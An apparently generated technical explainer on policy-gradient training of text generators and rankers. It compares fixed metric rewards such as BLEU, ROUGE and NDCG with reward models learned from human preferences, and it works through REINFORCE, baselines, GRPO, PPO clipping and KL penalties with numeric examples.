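# Policy-gradient training of text generators and rankers: fixed rewards compared with rewards learned from human preferences

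## What is a fixed reward, and what is a reward learned from preferences?

In policy-gradient training, a machine-learning model samples outputs, a scoring rule gives each output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers have used this method since the mid-2010s to train neural networks that write text, and they also use it to train systems that rank search results, products or job candidates. It is now a standard late stage in training large language models.

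A fixed reward is a scoring rule that an engineer writes before training starts. For some tasks, the rule can count the word sequences that an output shares with a reference answer, or run a program's unit tests. For other tasks, researchers use a reward learned from preferences. They ask people which of two outputs they like better, fit a neural network to the answers, and use the network's score as the reward.

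### A summariser and a search ranker

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to condense Reddit posts into summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Such a model writes from left to right. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the post and whatever it has written so far, and draws one. The probability of a whole summary $y$ for a post $x$ is the product of these steps, which is how Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, define conditional text generation in general:

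$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

A search ranker receives a query and a set of candidate documents and must put the documents in order. In *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, Singh and Joachims (2019) describe each document by features that capture how well it matches the query, and a scoring model turns those features into a number. An ordinary search engine would then sort by that number, but sorting makes training difficult because a small change in a score either leaves the order unchanged or swaps two documents. Oosterhuis (2021) points out in *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* that this leaves no gradient to follow. Singh and Joachims therefore draw the ranking at random. They pick the top document with a probability that grows with its score, then pick each subsequent document the same way from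 those that remain. A document with a far higher score than the others almost always comes first, while documents with nearly equal scores often swap places.

Text generators and rankers are both policies. A policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs given an input. The outputs are token sequences for a generator and orderings for a ranker. Policy-gradient training can train either, because it only needs to sample an output, compute its probability, and receive a score for it.

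### What training on reference texts leaves out

A summariser is usually trained on reference texts, here the summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts, to maximise the probability of each token given the reference tokens before it. Policy-gradient training of text generators normally starts from a model already trained this way, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ possible ten-word sentences, and a model that started by choosing words at random would almost never produce one worth rewarding.

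During next-token training, the model only continues text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own text. One odd word then puts it in a position unlike any in the training data, where further odd words become more likely. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this discrepancy exposure bias. An obvious fix is to feed the model some of its own words during training while keeping the reference as the target, but the model's words and the reference can become misaligned. Ranzato and colleagues give an example in which the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The target for the fifth word is still "walk", so the training step pushes the model towards writing the word twice.

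The training loss also differs from the measures used in evaluation. It scores one word at a time, whereas researchers evaluate the finished text, often with BLEU or ROUGE, which measure its overlap with a reference. Neither metric is differentiable, so neither can directly replace the loss. Policy-gradient training avoids both problems because it uses the model's own samples and can work with any numerical score, even one that isn't differentiable.

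Stiennon and colleagues add a criticism of the training objective rather than the procedure. Maximum likelihood does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym, because each is a token that differs from the reference. It also trains the model to imitate every reference, including the bad ones. Removing exposure bias would not fix either problem.

Ranking methods have similar problems. Oosterhuis notes that many older methods minimise errors on pairs of documents without considering the whole list, so a lower loss often doesn't produce the best ranking. Others maximise the probability of one ideal ordering per query, though several orderings are often equally good. A summariser that has to match one reference has much the same problem.

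### Two places a score can come from

A fixed reward is a scoring rule that someone specifies before training and does not fit to human preference data. Examples include BLEU, ROUGE and NDCG, a metric between 0 and 1 that is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of a ranking. Verifiable rewards are also fixed rewards. They come from a program that checks correctness and typically returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

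A learned preference reward is a score from a reward model, which is a network fitted to human comparisons, ratings or choices. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs in a way that has since become common. They showed people two summaries of the same post and asked which was better. They then took a copy of a summariser already trained to predict the next token, added a layer that outputs a single number, and adjusted the whole network until the preferred summary in each pair tended to get the higher number. That number served as the reward for a complete summary. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment, such as the points in a game. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the reward model as standing in for that part of the environment, except that the developers can shape it.

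*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. A person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the person should check a recent source. The person preferred the second, longer answer. A fixed reward with "Cyril Ramaphosa" as its answer key would give 1 to that answer and 0 to the other, regardless of the advice about sources. The preference record shows only which answer won, not whether it won for its accuracy, its caution or its length. A reward model trained on preferences has to infer the reason from many other comparisons, and it may infer it wrongly.

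### From comparisons to numbers

People supply choices, and policy-gradient training needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

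$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the gap between the scores appears on the right. Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the model expects 73% of judgements to favour the higher-scoring output, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The steps shrink because each extra point multiplies the odds by $e \approx 2.7$: from 1 to 1, to 2.7 to 1, to 7.4 to 1.

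To fit the reward model, researchers look for the network parameters $\theta$ under which the recorded choices are most probable. For one comparison on prompt $x$, with chosen output $y_c$ and rejected output $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the network scores the chosen summary 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. At 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13. If the network instead scores the rejected summary 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. Confident mistakes therefore have the most influence on the fitting, and pairs that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect.

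Adding 10 to every Bradley-Terry score doesn't change the model's predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0. Because people compare outputs for the same prompt, their comparisons don't establish whether a score of 3 on one post is better than a score of 2 on another. Unlike a test pass rate, a Bradley-Terry score is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

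The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. If A scores 1 point higher than B and B scores 1 point higher than C, it predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time. This is a strong assumption, and real judgements can violate it. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces the pattern. Because the model is probabilistic, it does allow for disagreement, which is common. On a subset of the summary comparisons, the researchers in the Stiennon study agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

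### Frozen rewards and human data

The word "fixed" is ambiguous because the literature also uses it for a reward model whose parameters do not change while the policy trains. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses "fixed reward model" in this sense. Such a model is still a learned preference reward, since its parameters came from people's choices and freezing affects only when they are updated. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, froze the reward model while they optimised the policy against it, and between rounds they collected new comparisons and retrained it on all the data gathered so far.

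The schedule matters because, as the policy improves, its outputs drift away from the ones that people compared, and the frozen reward model has to score text unlike the text it was fitted to. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) describes the same problem in evaluation, where a metric fitted to ratings from 2015 may fail to separate the best systems of 2019. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* reviews one response, which is to keep updating the reward model alongside the policy.

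Fixed rewards also depend on human judgement. ROUGE can score a summary of a Reddit post only by comparing it with one that a person wrote. NDCG needs a relevance label for each document, and Singh and Joachims leave open whether that label is a judge's subjective verdict or the probability that a user finds the document relevant. These metrics apply a formula that nobody fitted to preferences to the reference or label. A reward model instead has parameters fitted to human choices, so it can score a summary of a post on which no person has given an opinion, though it may generalise badly.

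The human data used in a fixed metric can also be poor. CNN/DailyMail is a standard collection of news articles with reference summaries. Stiennon's labellers preferred the first three sentences of each article to those references. A summariser trained on ROUGE against such references is therefore rewarded for resembling the text that the labellers liked less.

### Cases near the line

Some machine translation metrics are used like BLEU but, like reward models, are learned from human judgements. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) presents a metric that takes the source sentence, the machine translation and a reference translation, and outputs a score. One version was trained on about 12,000 translations of customer-support messages in which annotators had marked the errors. Another was trained on pairs in which raters had scored one translation above the other. On English-to-German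 test data from 2019, the pairwise version put about 71% of pairs in the same order as the human raters, against about 62% for BLEU (converted here from the published correlations of 0.427 and 0.248). *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes a variant that does not use a reference translation. BLEURT (Sellam and colleagues) needs only a few thousand human ratings because its network first trains on millions of artificially altered sentences. The targets in that earlier stage include BLEU and ROUGE scores, so a learned metric can be trained partly on fixed ones.

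COMET and BLEURT are learned preference rewards when used as rewards, whether or not they use a reference text. A third version of COMET fits this category less well because it predicts how much a human editor would have to change, which measures effort more than liking. Researchers built all of these metrics for evaluation, and that remains a main use. For instance, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) switches its primary metric from BLEU to COMET partway through.

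Adversarial discriminators fall outside both classes. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) proposes them for tasks such as poetry, where no good metric exists. A second network learns to tell real texts from the policy's own, and its estimate that a text is real serves as the reward. As the policy improves, the discriminator trains again on fresh samples. The reward is learned without anyone comparing or rating texts, and it measures resemblance to human writing. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to modern language models and multiplies the discriminator's score by a correctness check. Preferences can still affect the reward through the choice of examples. For a story-writing task, Damani, Puri and colleagues kept only human stories with high scores on Reddit, so readers' votes determined which stories the discriminator learned to treat as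 human.

The same story task used a language-model judge. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a commercial model from Google, chose the better of a generated story and a human one, and the policy was trained to produce stories the judge would choose. This reward fits better among the learned rewards, even though the researchers chose the model and wrote its prompt in advance, and fitted nothing themselves. Makers of commercial chat models commonly train them on human preferences, so the judge's choices probably reflect such preferences indirectly, from people and tasks unknown to whoever uses it. Such a reward calls for caution, and Damani and colleagues evaluated the stories with a different, stronger judge to reduce the risk that the policy had merely adapted to the first.

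User clicks can supply either kind of reward. A click is a choice, so a model fitted to clicks yields a learned preference reward. Stiennon and colleagues trace their method to search engines, where researchers had long fitted ranking functions to click data. But an engineer can also use clicks in place of a judge's labels in a metric such as NDCG, and then the formula is fixed and only its inputs come from users. Either way, the clicks need correcting, because people look at the top of a list more than at the bottom. Suppose that 80% of users look at the first result and 20% at the fifth, and that 8% click the first and 4% the fifth. Users who looked at the fifth result clicked it 20% of the time, twice the 10% rate for the first. *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (2019) trains a ranking policy on such biased and noisy feedback.

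The labour and computing time available often determine which reward a project can use. The training set for the Reddit summariser took thousands of labeller hours, and the released data contain 64,832 comparisons. Each doubling of the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Training the larger policy took roughly 320 GPU-days, but much of that computation would presumably be needed with any reward, since the policy has to generate samples and learn from them.

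| Reward | Origin of the scoring rule | Human data needed | Main cost | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE | Formula | Reference text for each input | Writing references; scoring is nearly free | Fixed |
| Correctness check | Program | Answer key or unit tests | Writing the checks | Fixed |
| NDCG | Formula | Relevance labels | Labelling documents | Fixed |
| Reward model | Network fitted to comparisons | Tens of thousands of choices in the Reddit case | Labeller hours; a network pass per output | Learned preference |
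| COMET, BLEURT | Network fitted to judgements of translations | Thousands of judgements or more, usually plus references | Rating campaigns; a network pass per output | Learned preference |
| Discriminator | Network fitted to real and generated text | Example texts | Retraining during the run | Learned, without preferences |
| Language-model judge | Existing model plus a prompt | No new labels | A model call per judgement | Learned preference, probably at second hand |
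| Clicks | Formula or fitted model | Logs of user behaviour | A live service; correction for position | Either |

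## How does a policy gradient turn a score into a change in the model?

A BLEU score doesn't show which words of a translation contributed to it, and BLEU has no useful derivative. A policy gradient avoids both problems by differentiating the probability the model assigned to its output.

### From expected reward to REINFORCE

Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to output $y$ for prompt $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward. The aim is to raise the average reward over the outputs that the policy samples:

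$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

The sum runs over every possible output. A change in $\theta$ alters how often the policy produces an output but not the score that the output would get, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

With $10^{40}$ possible ten-word sentences, nobody can add up these terms. Nor can anyone estimate the sum by averaging over samples, because the terms lack the factor $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ that an average over the policy's outputs would have. The chain rule supplies it. Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, we can replace $\nabla\pi$ with $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$:

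$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is an average over the policy's own outputs, so a few samples give an estimate of it. The training program draws an output, obtains its score, computes the gradient of its log-probability, multiplies the two, and moves $\theta$ a small step in the resulting direction. The method is called REINFORCE, a name that Lambert traces to the paper that introduced it. For text, the log-probability of the output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the estimate becomes

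$$r(x,y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Without the factor $r$, this would be the gradient of ordinary next-token training on the sampled text instead of a reference text. REINFORCE is therefore close to training the model on its own outputs, with more weight on those that scored well.

A policy gradient uses the reward only as a multiplier and never differentiates it. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018), a survey of summarisation methods, attributes much of the method's popularity in that field to this property, which allows training on ROUGE.

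Suppose a policy has only two possible outputs, translation A with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$ and translation B otherwise. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p$ for A and $-p$ for B. At $p=0.5$, with a reward of 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, sampling A gives the gradient estimate $0.5\times0.3=0.15$, and sampling B gives $-0.5\times0.1=-0.05$. The average is 0.05, the true gradient. Both rewards are positive, so each update makes the sampled translation more likely, and A gains in the long run only because its updates are larger.

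### Variance, and why a baseline is harmless

Suppose we add 10 to both rewards. Sampling A now gives $0.5\times10.3=5.15$ and sampling B gives $-0.5\times10.1=-5.05$. The average is still 0.05, but the individual estimates differ from it by 5.1 instead of 0.1. Reducing the standard error to the size of the gradient now takes about 10,000 samples instead of 4. Real rewards can have an offset like this because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary.

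The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward and multiply the gradient by what is left, $r-b$, which is the advantage. The subtraction doesn't change the expected gradient, because the subtracted term averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

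The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof holds only if $b$ is the same for every output the policy might have sampled, so the baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the output whose reward it adjusts. If $b$ were that output's own reward, every advantage would be zero.

In the two-translation example, subtracting a baseline of 0.2 gives A an advantage of $+0.1$ and B an advantage of $-0.1$. Sampling A then gives $0.5\times0.1=0.05$, and sampling B gives $-0.5\times(-0.1)=0.05$. Either sample alone now gives the exact gradient.

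The mean reward for the prompt is usually a good baseline $b$. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) calculates the variance of the gradient estimate by assuming that the reward and the gradient of the log-probability are independent. The variance is then the mean squared length of the log-probability gradient times the mean of $(r-b)^2$, which is smallest when $b$ is the mean reward. The assumption can't be strictly true, since the expected gradient would then be zero and the policy would have nothing to learn, but as an approximation it explains why most baselines in use are estimates of the mean.

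### Choosing the baseline

If a policy writes four translations of one sentence, with BLEU scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, the advantages calculated from those scores differ considerably between common baselines.

The baseline that takes the least computation is a running average of all rewards during training. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a strong choice that adds no parameters. However, it does not adjust for how hard the prompt is. If the average over all sentences is 0.35 and this sentence is unusually hard, all four translations receive negative advantages, including the best one. On an easy sentence, all four advantages would be positive. These errors cancel over many samples, but with fewer samples they add noise to the gradient. The problem is probably worse with a reward model, because its scores for different prompts are not comparable.

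Self-critical training uses a separate baseline for each prompt. The model writes an extra output greedily, taking the most probable token at every step, and the score of that output becomes the baseline. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) introduced the idea, and *Controllable Video Captioning with POS Sequence Guidance Based on Gated Fusion Network* (2019) explains its appeal. The greedy output is what the model would produce in use, so training encourages samples that score higher than the model's normal output and discourages those that score lower. If the greedy translation scores 0.25, the four advantages are $+0.05$, $-0.05$, $-0.05$ and $-0.15$. The method needs one more output and score per prompt, but no extra network.

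The greedy score can be far from the mean, which can limit how much it reduces the variance. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) reports lower gradient variance on image captioning after replacing the greedy score with a different baseline. The greedy baseline can also be used with learned rewards. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes ReMax, which scores the greedy response with a reward model and subtracts that score as the baseline.

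A third option is to predict the reward. Ranzato and colleagues trained a linear regression on their text generator's hidden states to estimate the final reward from the words written so far. They kept the regression's errors from changing the generator, to prevent feedback loops. In such actor-critic methods, the policy is the actor and the predictor, or value function, is the critic. In PPO for language models, the critic is normally another network about as large as the policy.

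A value function can give different tokens in one output different advantages. Lambert gives the example of a response with a reward of 0.73. The value function predicts 0.45 at an early token and 0.71 near the end, so the early token has an advantage of 0.28 and the late one 0.02. The late token gets little credit because the value function already predicted a good result by then. The other baselines described here assign one advantage to the whole text, so a clumsy word in a good translation becomes more likely along with the words around it.

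The finer credit is only as accurate as the critic's predictions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that a reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every earlier token. Ahmadian and colleagues tested how much a dialogue policy gained from relying on its critic by varying $\lambda$, a PPO setting that runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the advantage depends heavily on the critic's predictions for later tokens. At 1, it uses the reward actually received, and the critic serves only as a baseline. They tried 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the policy's reward rose with every increase. For their seven-billion-parameter models, the bias from the critic's mistakes evidently outweighed the benefit of lower variance.

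Leave-one-out needs no critic. It samples several outputs for the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the mean reward of the others. With $K$ outputs,

$$A_k=r_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq k}r_i=\frac{K}{K-1}\big(r_k-\bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of all $K$ rewards. The policy draws its outputs independently, so the other outputs' rewards don't depend on output $k$, and the proof above still applies. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) sets out that argument and also recommends the form on the right, which is easier to program because the outputs share one baseline. For the translation scored 0.30, the other three average 0.167, so its advantage is $+0.13$. The two middle translations get 0 and the worst gets $-0.13$.

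Ahmadian and colleagues compared these methods on the Reddit summarisation data from the Stiennon study, using the same reward model throughout and GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the reference 77.9% of the time after leave-one-out training with four samples per prompt, 70.7% after REINFORCE with a running average, and 67.6% after PPO. On a dialogue dataset with a Llama model, the figures were 64.1%, 55.3% and 32.0%. The last gap is too large to attribute to the algorithm alone. The PPO policy's replies averaged about 17 tokens, against about 61 for leave-one-out, which suggests a problem with the PPO run that better tuning might have fixed. Even so, the experiments show that a simple baseline can be enough when the starting model is already good. Ahmadian and colleagues did not try BLEU or ROUGE as rewards, so it is unclear whether the same ordering holds for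 them.

### GRPO and the division by the standard deviation

GRPO, which DeepSeekMath introduced, also compares several outputs for one prompt. It subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The four BLEU scores have a mean of 0.20. Their deviations from it are 0.10, 0, 0 and $-0.10$, so the variance is $(0.01+0+0+0.01)/4=0.005$ and the standard deviation is about 0.071. Dividing gives advantages of about $+1.41$, 0, 0 and $-1.41$. (A program that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the variance would get $\pm1.22$.)

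| Baseline | Value in the example | Advantages | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | Nothing |
| Running average | 0.35 (assumed) | −0.05, −0.15, −0.15, −0.25 | One stored number |
| Greedy output | 0.25 (assumed) | +0.05, −0.05, −0.05, −0.15 | One more output and score per prompt |
| Value function | 0.22 (assumed, at the first token) | +0.08, −0.02, −0.02, −0.12 | A critic trained alongside the policy |
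| Leave-one-out | 0.167, 0.20, 0.20, 0.233 | +0.13, 0, 0, −0.13 | Several outputs per prompt |
| GRPO | 0.20, then division by 0.071 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | Several outputs per prompt |

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the reward's scale. Some programs report BLEU from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1. On that scale, scores of 30, 20, 20 and 10 have a standard deviation of 7.1, and the advantages are again $\pm1.41$ and 0. This is convenient when an engineer switches rewards, because the updates stay roughly the same size. But it also makes small differences count as much as large ones. Scores of 0.21, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19 produce the same advantages, although no reader would care about a BLEU difference of 0.01.

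If all four translations score 0.20, both the numerator and the denominator are zero. Programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *AgentMath* (2025) does, so every advantage is zero. The group has used computing time, but its rewards contribute nothing to the policy update. This happens whenever the scores are equal, whether the translations are all excellent or all terrible. Leave-one-out has the same limitation because it also uses only differences within the group.

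Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer in eight is right, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples the advantages, to $+2.65$ for the right answer and $-0.38$ for each wrong one. If four in eight are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division only doubles them, to $\pm1$. The division therefore gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or wrong, relative to those in between.

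Lambert describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops the division to remove this bias, and shows that its advantages equal the leave-one-out advantages times a constant. But he notes that dropping the division also reduces the weight of hard questions with one right answer among many wrong ones, and the model may have the most to learn from these. Which effect matters more probably depends on the mix of questions.

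### PPO's clipped objective

Generating text is slow, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on each batch of samples. After the first step, however, the samples come from a policy that no longer exists. PPO corrects for this with the ratio between the current and the old probability of each token $y_t$:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

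Multiplying the advantage by $\rho_t$ gives more weight to tokens that the current policy would choose more often than the old one did. Taken too far, this correction encourages very large updates. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore proposed to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

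where the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2.

If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it and its advantage is positive, the gradient raises its probability until it reaches 0.12. Above 0.12, the clipped term is the smaller of the two, so the objective is flat and the token no longer affects the update. If the advantage is negative, the gradient lowers the probability until it reaches 0.08, below which the objective is also flat. Taking the minimum of the two terms matters when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. If updates for other tokens have lowered the probability of a token with a positive advantage to 0.07, the unclipped term is smaller and the gradient still pushes the probability back up. Clipping thus limits only changes in the direction set by the advantage, and it doesn't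 limit them strictly, because updates for other tokens can still push the probability past 0.12.

Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, using small policy networks that began with random parameters. They scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. With clipping at $\varepsilon=0.2$, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty, it was $-0.39$, worse than random, mainly because of a very bad result on one task.

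A pretrained language model is a very different starting point, and there is less evidence that it needs the protection of clipping. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average in their runs, and that removing it did no harm. DeepSeekMath's GRPO objective includes the same clipping, but its experiments made only one update per batch. The ratio is exactly 1 at the first update, so clipping could not have had any effect. Clipping matters more when training reuses samples several times or takes them from an outdated copy of the policy.

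### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Clipping limits the size of each update, but many small updates can still carry the policy a long way. A KL penalty limits the total distance from the starting model, $\pi_0$. Liu, Shi and Sun give the usual objective, written here with $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

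This amounts to replacing the reward with $r(x,y)-\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$. If the policy has made an output ten times as likely as it was under the starting model, the output's reward falls by $\beta\log 10\approx2.3\beta$. The REINFORCE update remains valid even though the new reward depends on the policy's parameters. That dependence adds only the term $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi]$ to the gradient, and the baseline proof showed that this term is zero.

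The objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)+\beta\log Z$. After we substitute this for the reward, the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel and the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

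The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy multiplies each output's probability under the starting model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so the probabilities sum to 1.

Consider a maths problem with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a starting model that solves it 20% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, right answers gain a factor of $e^{1/0.5}=e^2\approx7.39$ and wrong answers a factor of $e^0=1$. The new success rate is

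$$\frac{0.2\times7.39}{0.2\times7.39+0.8\times1}=\frac{1.478}{2.278}\approx0.65$$

With a stronger penalty of $\beta=1$, the optimal model would answer correctly about 40% of the time, and with a weaker one of $\beta=0.1$, more than 99.9%. The probability of each correct answer is multiplied by the same factor, so a correct solution that was twice as common as another stays twice as common. If the starting model has no chance of solving the problem, neither does the optimal model.

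This is the best an ideal policy could do, and training may not come near it. For a problem that the starting model solves once in 1,000 attempts, the formula with $\beta=0.5$ gives a success rate of only 0.7%. If the policy samples eight answers at a time, 99% of its groups would at first contain no right answer, and the reward from those groups would not change the policy.

The formula also shows that the effect of $\beta$ depends on the units of the reward. With $\beta=1$, a Bradley-Terry score gap of 1 raises the better output's probability relative to the other by a factor of 2.7, which matches the odds that people prefer it. A BLEU gap of 0.1, which can be a substantial difference between translations, would raise it by a factor of only $e^{0.1}\approx1.11$. If a fixed and a learned reward are compared at the same $\beta$, one may therefore change its policy much more than the other.

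GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards but leaves the KL penalty unchanged. With large groups, this has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by that standard deviation, so the penalty becomes relatively weaker as the rewards in a group get closer together. GRPO with this division therefore has a different optimum from the one above.

Many recent projects omit the penalty. AgentMath and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) dropped it to encourage exploration in mathematical reasoning, and Lambert notes that it has become less common as verifiable rewards have spread. There is more reason to keep it with reward models, since Ahmadian and colleagues warn that optimising a reward model's score without a penalty makes the text less coherent.

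### Where the origin of the reward matters

These derivations don't depend on where $r$ comes from, so the estimator, the baseline proof, the clipping and the optimum are the same whether the reward comes from BLEU, a unit test or a reward model. The same algorithm can also train a ranker. In *ProRank*, Li, Shakir and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to teach small language models to label a document "1" if it is relevant to a query and "0" if it isn't, with one fixed reward for a valid label and another for the right one.

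The zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, but this is also harmless with a suitable baseline. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the leave-one-out or GRPO advantages. It doesn't change the optimal policy either, because the exponentiated scores and their normalizer $Z$ are multiplied by the same factor. DeepSeekMath argues that comparing responses within a group naturally suits reward models, since they also learn from comparisons.

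How sparse a reward is does affect training. A correctness check often gives 0 to almost every answer. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight answers contains no right one with probability $0.95^8\approx66\%$, so about two thirds of the groups give no learning signal. With 64 answers per question, as in DeepSeekMath, this falls to about 4%, but generation takes eight times as much compute. A reward model gives partial credit, so the policy can learn from the better of two bad answers if the reward model ranks them correctly.

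Exact ties are common with rewards that take only a few values. Reasoning Curriculum handles them by keeping only groups that contain at least one right and one wrong answer. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of failed and successful runs, lists the variance within groups among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero. A reward model, by contrast, rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score, so one usually scores higher even when people couldn't tell them apart. GRPO's division can then turn that meaningless gap into an advantage as large as one from a real difference in quality.

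Random errors in the reward that are unrelated to the output average out when the advantage is a plain difference, for the same reason that a baseline does, so they only slow learning. Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to a reward model's scores and found that leave-one-out training held up better than a method that trains only on the best-scoring sample, where one error can determine which sample is used. Systematic errors don't average out, and they affect the policy gradient in the same way as real differences in quality. If a reward model overrates long summaries, every long sample gets an undeserved bonus, and the policy learns to write long summaries. BLEU also makes systematic errors, such as penalising a correct synonym whenever the reference uses another word.

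The reward also affects how much memory and compute a run needs. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that PPO with a reward model may require four models in memory at once: the policy, the starting model for the KL penalty, the critic and the reward model. Leave-one-out and GRPO don't need the critic, and a formula or a correctness check replaces the reward model. Reasoning Curriculum uses GRPO-style advantages, a correctness check and no KL penalty, so it needs only the policy. Generating a large group of samples still takes time, even when scoring them takes almost no compute.

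## What happened when text generators were trained on metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE?

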